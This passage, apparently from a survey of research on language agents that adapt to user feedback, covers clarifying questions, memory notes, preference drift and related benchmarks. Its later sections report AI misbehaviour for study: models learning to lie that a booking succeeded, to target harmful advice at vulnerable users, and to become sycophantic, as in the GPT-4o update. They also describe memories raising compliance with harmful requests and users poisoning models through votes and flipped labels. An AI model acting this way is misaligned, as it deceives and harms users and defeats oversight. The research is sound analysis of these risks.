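| ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces, programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini, language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was 7 points, but two thirds of it came from the language puzzles. On ten further tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze, RL²F raised the average by nearly 5 points. It beat both other versions on seven of them, but made the model slightly worse at editing code and at a word-chaining game.

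Every correction also gives the student another try, so a rising score doesn't prove that the student used the advice. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) separated the two effects and found that repeated attempts explain a large share of the improvement in such conversations. Good outside teachers also helped, but the student's ability mattered more than the choice of teacher. Klissarov and colleagues gave all their students the same number of turns, so extra tries alone cannot explain RL²F's lead. However, a student could also gain just by learning to change its answer more often. Telling some students only "wrong, try again" would have shown how much the content of the hints mattered.

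In a final experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's criticisms. It could then criticise and correct its own work without seeing the solution, and did better this way than with the teacher's help.

### Asking for missing information

A student that waits for corrections may give several wrong answers to a question it could have clarified. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same training in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, but also look at whether the model asks for help. They trained Gemma 3 12B in conversations of up to four turns and discounted the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so a correct answer earned 1 on the first turn and 0.34 on the fourth. The trained model kept improving for up to ten turns. A stronger teacher helped during testing but made little difference in training.

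With this training alone, the model was slow to start asking questions, so the researchers added an earlier stage called Q-priming. When the student gave a wrong answer on turn $t$, they replaced the answer with a question with probability $0.75^t$, and trained the model to imitate the resulting conversations. To make the questions useful, they let the model see the solution while it wrote them.

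In the clearest test of this, a simulated "lazy user" left out most of a problem's details at first and supplied one more piece on each turn. The original model solved 92.0% of the maths problems when it received them whole, but 62.7% when they came in pieces. Social meta-learning raised accuracy on the piecemeal problems to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% for reinforcement learning on single answers. With Q-priming, the model was also more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question and made far fewer premature guesses.

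The lazy user provides the next piece of information whatever the model says, so this is an easy test of asking questions. A model that asked poor questions, or just waited, could do as well as one that asked good ones. Real users may find needless questions annoying. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained with simulated users, some of whom held back information until it asked. The agent then began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, and its developers had to add penalties to reduce them.

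### When the correction is wrong

In these student-teacher conversations, a correction comes only after a wrong answer. The student can therefore learn that any objection means it was wrong, and giving in never lowers its reward. But real users sometimes object to correct answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user objects to 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the user will object to 18 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so a model that always gives in will abandon a correct answer 31% of the time when the user objects.

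None of the four main studies (LaMer, RL²F, social meta-learning and Meta-TTL) reports an experiment with deliberately wrong feedback. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but leave the question open. Research in this field commonly assumes that feedback is reliable. *DRIFT* (2026), another method for training models to correct their answers, also assumes a consistent user and notes that this is standard practice.

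Tests on other models suggest the risk is real. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. When told that it was right, it abandoned no more than 3% of its correct answers, so most of the losses were a response to the criticism.

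False criticism does not always do lasting harm. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved more on maths problems when told that every answer was incorrect than when told that every answer was correct, apparently because criticism made them recheck their work and praise made them overconfident. In *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026), a video-search model recovered from one misleading hint after three correct ones. However, a model needs the user to confirm a preference, whereas it can recheck a calculation on its own.

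A possible remedy is to include wrong corrections in training. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) used conversations in which the other party was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Training models only to accept persuasion, or only to resist it, made them worse at the other. Training them on a balanced mixture improved both. In RL²F, the teacher could object to some correct answers, with the reward still depending on the student's final answer.

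### When there is no answer to check

A designer can mix in wrong corrections only if they know which ones are wrong. A maths problem comes with a solution to check corrections against, but a request for a friendlier email does not. The user may reject a draft but be unable to describe a better one, or may change their mind about what they want after seeing it. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only problems with checkable answers and fixed goals.

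The transfer results are weak evidence that skill at using maths corrections carries over to preferences. Two of the ten further tasks in the RL²F study concerned preferences. The score for finding out what a user wants rose from 29.3 to 32.5, while the score for recommending films barely changed (69.3 to 69.6).

Other methods do without a known answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message $o$ to judge each word or word fragment $y_i$ of the model's response to a request $x$:

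$$\log \frac{P(y_i \text{ given } x, y_{<i} \text{ and } o)}{P(y_i \text{ given } x \text{ and } y_{<i})}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives a word, and $y_{<i}$ is the response up to that point. The ratio compares the probability of each word in the response after and before the model sees the user's reaction. Suppose a user who wanted only "yes" or "no" complains about also getting an explanation. If the complaint lowers the probability of the explanation's first word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in future. The method can learn from requests with no correct answer, but it relies on the complaint being justified. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) replaces the answer key with written feedback from another language model, whose standards may not match the user's.

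People's feedback is also less helpful than a teacher's. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), chatbot users described giving vague corrections, and some restarted the conversation when it went badly, which discards everything the model could have learned from it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback from a simulated user helped Gemini 3 Flash fix errors in a text, but the average benefit fell from 9.2 to 3.2 percentage points when the feedback was less specific.

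Users may also be polite about failures or not notice them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models every night on the day's apparently successful attempts. In one condition, a separate model identified these attempts from simulated users' reactions. In a customer-service test where the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, this model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

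## Adapting a deployed agent to its user

An agent that works for one person for months has to decide whether to ask a question or just try something, what to learn from a correction, where to keep the lesson, and when to stop relying on it. In most experiments, researchers make these choices for the agent. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a user states from those the agent must infer from behaviour. Stated preferences are usually more informative, but users state few of them.

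### Asking as one action among others

The theory of assistance games treats asking and acting as parts of one problem. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on the person's goal $\theta$, which only the person knows. Together they try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the assistant's. If we fix how the person behaves, the assistant faces the Bayes-adaptive problem again. The goal is the unknown task, and everything the person does is evidence about it. A question is an action that takes up some of the person's time and may change the belief, so the best assistant asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

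Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a rule for language agents. In their method, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to possible questions. The agent asks only if $V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$. $V^{\text{ask}}$ is the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus the burden of the exchange. $V^{\text{act}}$ is the expected reward of acting now, plus the expected benefit of any correction, minus the burden of that correction on the user.

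Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a user wants a short summary rather than a detailed one. The right version is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the user cannot have the first version corrected, acting now is worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can send back a wrong version, which also subtracts 0.1, acting now is worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$. Asking is then worse because the user would have to answer the question every time but correct the summary only 30% of the time. Now suppose a wrong version also does 0.5 of damage, perhaps because it has already gone to a client. Acting now is then worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$, so the assistant should ask.

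Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household where the agent cooks for people with hidden preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points below REVOIR. REVOIR's input included examples of other users' preferences, and without them it scored 49.5%. Those examples provided part of the prior information about users that a meta-RL agent would learn from its training distribution.

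In a second test, simulated users could correct the answers to ambiguous factual questions. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked few questions, and raising their reasoning effort generally made them ask even fewer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to write a better answer.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can also be valuable because its answer makes a later question useful. A bigger limitation is that language models played all the users and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question. The rule needs an accurate penalty to work well, but nobody knows how much an interruption bothers a particular person.

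### AssistanceZero and its human study

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger assistance game and tested the resulting assistant with people. A person builds a house in Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of about $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each correct block placement or removal earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

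Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even a carefully tuned version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A recurrent network predicts the block at every position and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. If the network gives a stone block an 80% chance of being right, placing it has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. At 40%, the expected reward is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

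This assistant built 27% of each unseen house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. Its weights stayed fixed during a test, as in RL². In a separate run without the recurrent memory, it contributed nothing.

The assistants' performance depended on which simulated person they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried models that build houses almost optimally. One of these completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Assistants trained with such models did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best assistants trained with a model that imitated recordings of five people and added some planning, and this model completed 44% in five minutes. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions, so a little human data can make a simulated user much more realistic.

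Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants: AssistanceZero, one trained to imitate a human helper, and an expert human. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that, after they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others itself.

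This study provides limited evidence about personal assistants for two reasons. The researchers assigned the houses, and each participant used AssistanceZero for only one of them, so it had no chance to learn anything lasting about a person. It also could not ask questions, which the theory includes as a possible action, because the Minecraft assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

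### Why an agent needs both questions and corrections

Over several months, the person's goal may also change, which researchers call preference drift. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system at Meta for this case. The system, PAHF, combines an ordinary language model with a separate file of notes for each user, and handles each task in three steps:

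1. The agent searches the user's notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes do not settle it, the agent asks one question and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and the answer.
3. If the user objects, a language model judges whether the objection contains anything worth remembering. If so, it rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one when no existing note is similar enough.

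In one example, Kate asks for a drink, and the agent asks which she likes and stores "Coke". The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea and learns that her preference has changed to coffee.

PAHF has no outer loop to meta-train its weights, so its ability to use feedback comes from the language model's earlier training and from written prompts. Meta-training could improve note-writing, judging by the reflector of Shalev and colleagues.

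Liang and colleagues prove a bound on PAHF's mistakes. Suppose the user sets $T$ tasks and changes preferences at most $K$ times. A fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous given what the agent knows, and on each of these it asks $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers. The expected number of mistakes is then

$$O\big(K + \gamma T m^{-k}\big),$$

which means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The first term is one mistake per change of mind, after which a correction updates the notes. The second is the ambiguity that remains after the questions. Take 100 tasks, two changes of mind, 30% ambiguous tasks and questions with four possible answers, and let the constant be 1. Without questions the bound is 32 mistakes, with one question per ambiguous task it is 9.5, and with two it is about 3.9.

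Questions alone cannot detect a change in the user's preference, because the agent asks only when it is unsure. Once it has noted "Coke", a request for Kate's favourite drink no longer looks ambiguous. The proof considers one change at a random moment in $T$ tasks. Nothing the agent sees depends on when the change happens, so even the best policy makes about $T/4$ mistakes on average, or 25 in 100 tasks. An agent that keeps following its old note makes about $T/2$, or 50 in 100. Corrections, by contrast, arrive only after the agent has made a mistake.

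The agent in the proof never asks about something it thinks it knows, but a real agent could occasionally check its notes with the user. If it checked a preference before every tenth task, it would ask ten questions per 100 tasks, and a change at a random moment would cause 4.5 mistakes on average. Such checks are unnecessary if the user reliably objects to mistakes, but many users don't object. Some customers even thanked Kongsilp's agent for its failures.

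The bound also assumes that users answer truthfully and that their corrections reveal the right action. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle mistaken feedback, so a careless remark can overwrite a correct note.

### PAHF's two benchmarks

The experiments used 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. The robot's users had deliberately unusual preferences that depended on the situation, such as herbal tea when drowsy. The shopping agent chose one of three products or none, and a product was acceptable only if all three of its features suited the user. Each agent first learned from feedback and was then tested without it. Then every user's preferences changed, and the agent repeated both phases.

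| Tasks completed correctly | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the user's preferences changed, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than a robot with no memory. It rarely asked anything, because its outdated notes seemed to cover every request. In the shopping tests, however, the agent that could only ask questions improved after the change, as did every other agent with a memory, so the new preferences may have been easier to learn there.

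Corrections account for most of PAHF's success in these tests. Adding questions to the corrections raised the scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest gain is well within the margin of error. The questions helped more during learning, when they prevented early mistakes. The agent could ask only one question per task, a tight limit in a shop where three features matter.

All the users were simulated, and their preferences changed completely and all at once. The robot's users even reversed the reasoning behind their choices, for example by seeking stimulation when drowsy instead of resting. Real people are more likely to change one habit and keep the rest, which makes it more important not to overwrite notes that are still correct.

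### Guessing preferences from past behaviour

An agent could avoid asking some questions by looking at what its user has done before. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 tasks in a web shop, a discussion forum and a map service. The instructions leave out something that only the user's history reveals. For instance, a user may ask for the travel time between two places without mentioning that they cycle, which changes the answer.

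The researchers gave each of ten invented users twelve preferences. A language model that knew these preferences then carried out tasks as each user, and screenshots of its actions became the user's history. On a new task, the tested agent retrieved the two most relevant records, had a small language model infer a preference from them, and acted on it. The best results came from Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
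|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7.7% |
| The user's history | 15.6% |
| The history of a user with opposing preferences | 7.5% |
| All twelve preferences in writing | 68.3% |
| Only the preference or preferences the task needed | 82.9% |

Giving the agent another user's history removed the whole improvement, so the improvement came from personalisation. Few personalisation studies include this check. But the improvement was small, and most failures came after retrieval. The agent found the relevant record on about 345 of the 480 tasks but acted in line with the right preference on only 133. It completed 63 of those, plus 12 others. Even when it had worked out what the user wanted, it often clicked the wrong thing, repeated the same steps or failed to stop.

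The raw histories usually contained enough information to identify the preference, as two people who looked at 60 of them did so 86% of the time on average. Screenshots are a poor index for retrieving that information, though. For example, adding a product to a wish list looks much like adding it to a basket, and the agent retrieved the right record for that preference only 5% of the time. The success rate was 8.3% on tasks that depended on two preferences, compared with 22.9% on tasks that depended on one.

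Shin and colleagues tested a deliberately simple method, so a stronger model reading the histories would probably do better. For now, the gap between 15.6% and 68.3% is a good reason to record a preference when a user states it, rather than making the agent infer it again from old activity.

### In context, in weights or both

PAHF's notes affect the agent only through its input. The alternative is to train the agent's weights on its experience. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They ran the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent received the tasks in each environment one at a time, in five different orders. They scored only the attempts the agent made at a task before learning from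 it, so the scores measure how much earlier experience helps on new tasks.

For adaptation in context, the researchers gave the agent records of its earlier attempts and their results, and tried four rules for what to keep. For adaptation in weights, they trained a small set of added weights with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely. SDPO trains the model towards the predictions it makes when it is also given a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. Using each option alone, or pairing a context rule with a training method, gives 14 mechanisms, plus a baseline that does not adapt.

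| Success rate | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only, SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights only, GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only, best rule | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| The same rule with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

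Most of the improvement came from context. Adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules, but by only 2.2 points under the best one, where the standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3. SDPO raised the average under two rules and lowered it under the other two.

Adaptation in context had a side effect similar to the problem with PAHF's questions-only agent. When the model had past attempts to copy, it looked up less, which saved time, but it also stopped checking details specific to the new task. On the database problems, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. GRPO restored much of this checking, apparently because it rewarded successful attempts, which still included the checks.

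These results don't transfer directly to personal feedback. The feedback came from the environments, such as tests that the code had to pass, and every round of learning used 16 graded attempts at the same task. One round on each of the 22 code tasks therefore requires 352 grades, which a test suite can provide overnight but a user never will. The best rule for choosing what to keep in context retained the earliest successes and added nothing once the space was full. That suits an environment that stays the same, but if a user's preferences changed, the rule would keep outdated examples and leave no room for new ones.

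### When to leave a note out

An agent shouldn't always use the notes it has stored. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that decides, for each task, whether to use no memory, show the agent past cases, show it general advice, or write new advice first. The controller keeps learning from whether each task succeeds. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 solved on its first attempt, using whichever of two versions of the controller did better on each benchmark.

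| Benchmark | No memory | Always reads both memories | Controller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge, long conversations | 52.8% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| BBEH, reasoning | 33.3% | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| BigCodeBench, programming | 48.1% | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 52.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |

On the two programming benchmarks, always reading the memory gave worse results than having no memory, although the difference on BigCodeBench was tiny. Reading the memory can also hurt in conversations with a user. In one, a user planning a conference said it was in June and later corrected this to July. The most similar past cases all contained advice to treat a user's earlier statements as firm requirements, and with those cases in its input, the model kept using June. When the controller instead selected general advice about spotting contradictions, the model used July.

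The controller also discounts old evidence. After each task, it multiplies the weight of everything it has learned by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.95, a result from 14 tasks ago counts about half as much as a new one. This discount applies to the controller's estimates but not to the stored notes. Zhao and colleagues leave ageing and removing notes to future work.

A similar discount on notes would be a crude way to forget a user's preferences, because it would discard an allergy mentioned once as readily as a passing taste for short emails. Xu and colleagues observe that preferences about tone and style are often stable across tasks, while preferences about particular subjects vary more with the situation. A better approach is to remove a note when something contradicts it, and to limit each note to the situations it came from.

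### One assistant, one new user

Suppose an assistant drafts emails and manages a calendar for a new user, who reads every email before it goes out. The assistant's file of notes starts empty, so it has no record of what tone or length the user likes. It still writes a draft without asking, because the user can quickly correct a bad one. But it asks before accepting a meeting invitation, because other people will act on the acceptance.

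Over the first month the user makes ten corrections. Three apply only to the current email (the meeting is at three, not two), so the assistant fixes the draft and stores nothing. Five are general, such as signing off with a first name. The other two apply to certain people: keep emails to clients under five sentences, and write formally to the lawyer. The assistant stores these last seven corrections as notes, each with a date, the situation it applies to and the user's own words. Seven short notes fit in the model's input, so it can read all of them every time instead of relying on a search that might miss one.

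The assistant saves the user's corrections as notes and doesn't update its weights. Ten corrections are fewer than the 16 graded attempts that Mirtaheri and colleagues used for a single round on one task. Ten comparisons might be enough for a personal reward model to begin to help, but a correction like "keep it under five sentences" states the preference directly, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it from comparisons. The user can also read and delete notes, which matters because a record of someone's preferences can be misused.

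In the third month the user expands a four-sentence email to a client into three paragraphs. The user may want longer emails for this client only, or may have changed their mind about all clients. Suppose the assistant estimates a 40% chance that the change applies to all clients. Its next email to a different client then has a 40% chance of needing correction if it assumes the change is only for this client, and a 60% chance if it assumes the change is for everyone. Answering a question with two buttons, "all clients" and "just this one", would take the user perhaps a quarter of the effort of a correction. That is less than the 0.4 corrections expected from the better guess, so the assistant asks.

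The user taps "all clients". The assistant writes a new note and removes the old one from the model's input, so that the input never contains contradictory instructions. It keeps the old note in the file with an end date, in case the user later asks for short emails again.

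## How adapting to feedback goes wrong

The email assistant learned the right lessons because its user read every draft and objected to each mistake. Approval is a less reliable sign that the agent has helped when people cannot see what it did, or when they like an answer that harms them later. In those cases, an agent that adapts well learns to win approval whether or not it helps anyone.

### Learning which users to mislead

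In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users tempted by a harmful habit gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

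Most real people would not reward such advice. The researchers therefore repeated the second experiment with a user population in which only 2% were open to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

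| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for the 2% | 80.2% |

Training favors the policy that targets the vulnerable 2% of users, and the other 98% notice no change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the resulting model from the original.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether the weather suited their trip.

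Language models played all the users, so we can't infer from the experiments how many real people would reward such behaviour. Some people do reward bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat in which a user praised a model for responses that broke its safety rules.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial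 on its own. OpenAI did not say how much each one contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured approval and the model had become too good at getting approval. In an earlier post, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

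### Does remembering a user increase agreement?

OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either the conversations or short profiles distilled from them. The models judged ten personal conflicts in which an online community had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. With a profile, the share of responses that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The share did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Models given a profile were also told to personalise their responses, which may account for part of the increase.

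A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller average effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing the user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the average increase shrank to 2.4 points.

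The way a system writes its notes can matter more. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows these rates for Mem0, a commercial memory system, and for three attempts to fix it, along with accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts.

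| What the model received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science questions | Accuracy at recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 6.1% | 1.5% | – |
| Mem0's notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| The notes, with a warning that they may be wrong | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also cover the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

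Mem0 tended to record what the user had said and leave out the assistant's correction. When the user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell to 6.9%. The two best fixes have drawbacks. Notes that covered the assistant's replies often recorded the misconception and its correction as one muddled opinion of the user's, and the summaries could not reconcile new information with old. A better note would record who held each view, for example "the user thinks X; the assistant disagreed."

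The evidence that human feedback is to blame for all of this is mixed. In three large collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable response only 1.5 to 10.6 points more often than the less agreeable one. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In one collection, however, the gap was 23.4 points on false claims about morals or relationships.

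Replacing people with simulated users doesn't remove the pressure to agree, because their judgments can add a bias of their own. When the researchers asked a language model to write grading rules for "supportiveness", the rules rewarded responses that validated the user's views. They trained a small model with rules for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and with rules for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the opposites.

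Even training a model to suit a preference about tone can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training increased errors by 11 points when users stated false beliefs.

### A preference held by 5% of users

An agent can also fail people whose feedback is perfectly honest. Suppose 5% of users want emails without a greeting and 95% want one, and that users' answers reflect their real preference 80% of the time. An answer against greetings is then four times as likely from someone in the smaller group. After $n$ such answers and none to the contrary, the probability that the user belongs to that group is

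$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8^n}{0.05 \times 0.8^n + 0.95 \times 0.2^n}.$$

| Consistent answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the unusual preference | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% | 93% |

An agent that acts on the more likely preference will keep writing greetings after the user has twice asked it not to. Each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, so only 51% of these users will answer correctly three times in a row. Even with ten answers, the agent needs seven against greetings before it stops, and 12% of these users will give fewer.

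The agent's reasoning is correct, and it serves the average user well. If it followed every user's first answer, it would satisfy 80% of users instead of 95%. After three answers, it satisfies 99% of users with the majority preference and 51% of those with the minority preference. The average of 96.8% doesn't show this gap, so a test should also report results by how common each preference is.

This agent may also never ask. An agent that is 95% sure can gain at most 0.05 from a perfect answer, so under REVOIR's rule it would not ask if the penalty for asking were 0.1.

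One remedy is to give unusual users more weight in training. If the agent started with a 20% belief that a user is in the minority, two answers consistent with that would raise the belief to 80%. The agent would then satisfy 64% of the minority, up from none, while the overall average would fall only from 95% to 94.4%. But the designer has to know which users are unusual, and the training data has to include enough of them.

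Letting users state their preferences directly is simpler. If a written instruction is right 99% of the time, one instruction raises the belief from 5% to 84%. The default still matters, because some users will not know that they can give instructions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (5% of whom would be 25 million people) and acknowledged that no single default could suit them all.

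### What feedback may change

Users should be able to decide how long their emails are, but their ratings should not teach an assistant to lie about having sent one. A designer can separate the two by letting feedback change only how the agent ranks the actions it is allowed to take:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{allowed}}(s)} \hat{R}_u(s, a).$$

Here $\hat{R}_u$ is the agent's estimate of what user $u$ wants, which feedback updates. The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{allowed}}(s)$ contains the actions permitted in situation $s$, and feedback does not change it. Subtracting a fixed penalty for forbidden actions would be weaker, because feedback can outweigh the penalty. If the penalty is 5 and high ratings raise a forbidden action's estimated reward from 2 to 6, the agent will start to take that action.

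Feedback should be able to change tone, length, format and favourite products, but not the agent's honesty about what it has done, its respect for other people's privacy or its refusal to help with serious harm. Some limits, such as a spending cap, are the user's to set, but the user should change them on a settings page so that the agent does not infer a higher cap from a few approving messages. The agent also has to check who is giving the feedback. If an incoming email tells it to forward all invoices to a new address, the agent should treat that instruction as content to process, because the sender has no authority to give it feedback.

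Keeping the limits fixed is harder in practice, because a language model usually has to judge whether a request is allowed, and its memories of the user can sway that judgement. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful requests along with ordinary memories about hobbies, work and daily life. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memories and 24.5% to 29.3% with them, depending on which of five memory systems it used. DeepSeek-V3.2's compliance rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. The effect was strongest when the memories concerned the same subject as the request, apparently because they suggested an innocent reason for it.

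A reminder not to treat personal information as a justification reduced compliance from 28.7% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini and a memory system called MemOS. That was below the 23.1% without memory, and the agent remained as good at answering questions about the user's past. With another system, A-Mem, compliance fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, but the agent's score on those questions dropped by almost a fifth. Testers should therefore repeat safety tests with realistic memories, because a model that passes with an empty memory may fail once it has memories of a user.

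### Malicious feedback

Some people will give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could insert false facts into a model and make it write less secure code for everyone. Poisoned feedback can also do harm without lowering ordinary test scores. *SAFER* (2025) reversed up to 5% of the labels in a set of comparisons, chosen carefully, which made a reward model worse at judging safety but largely preserved its judgement of general chat.

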